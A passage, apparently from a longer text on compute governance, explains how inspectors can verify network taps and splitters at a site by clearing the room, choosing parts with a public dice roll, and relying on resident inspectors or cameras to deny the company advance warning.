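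The inspector can reduce the problem by applying the commit-first order to the hardware. It first sends everyone away from the taps at a site and watches the doors, while the servers keep running. It then rolls dice, in full view of the company, to choose which splitters to take to a laboratory. Cankaya wants these parts to be easy to swap so that inspectors can remove them at very short notice. The company learns the choice immediately but can't reach the hardware to act on it.

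A trip to the site still leaks information, because a company that sees the van coming may have time to swap parts before the inspector clears the room. Inspectors who live at the site would remove this warning, as would cameras that already watch every tap. The cameras need checking too, but there are far fewer of them than records. If the inspector can check every camera, it doesn't need to hide which ones it checks.
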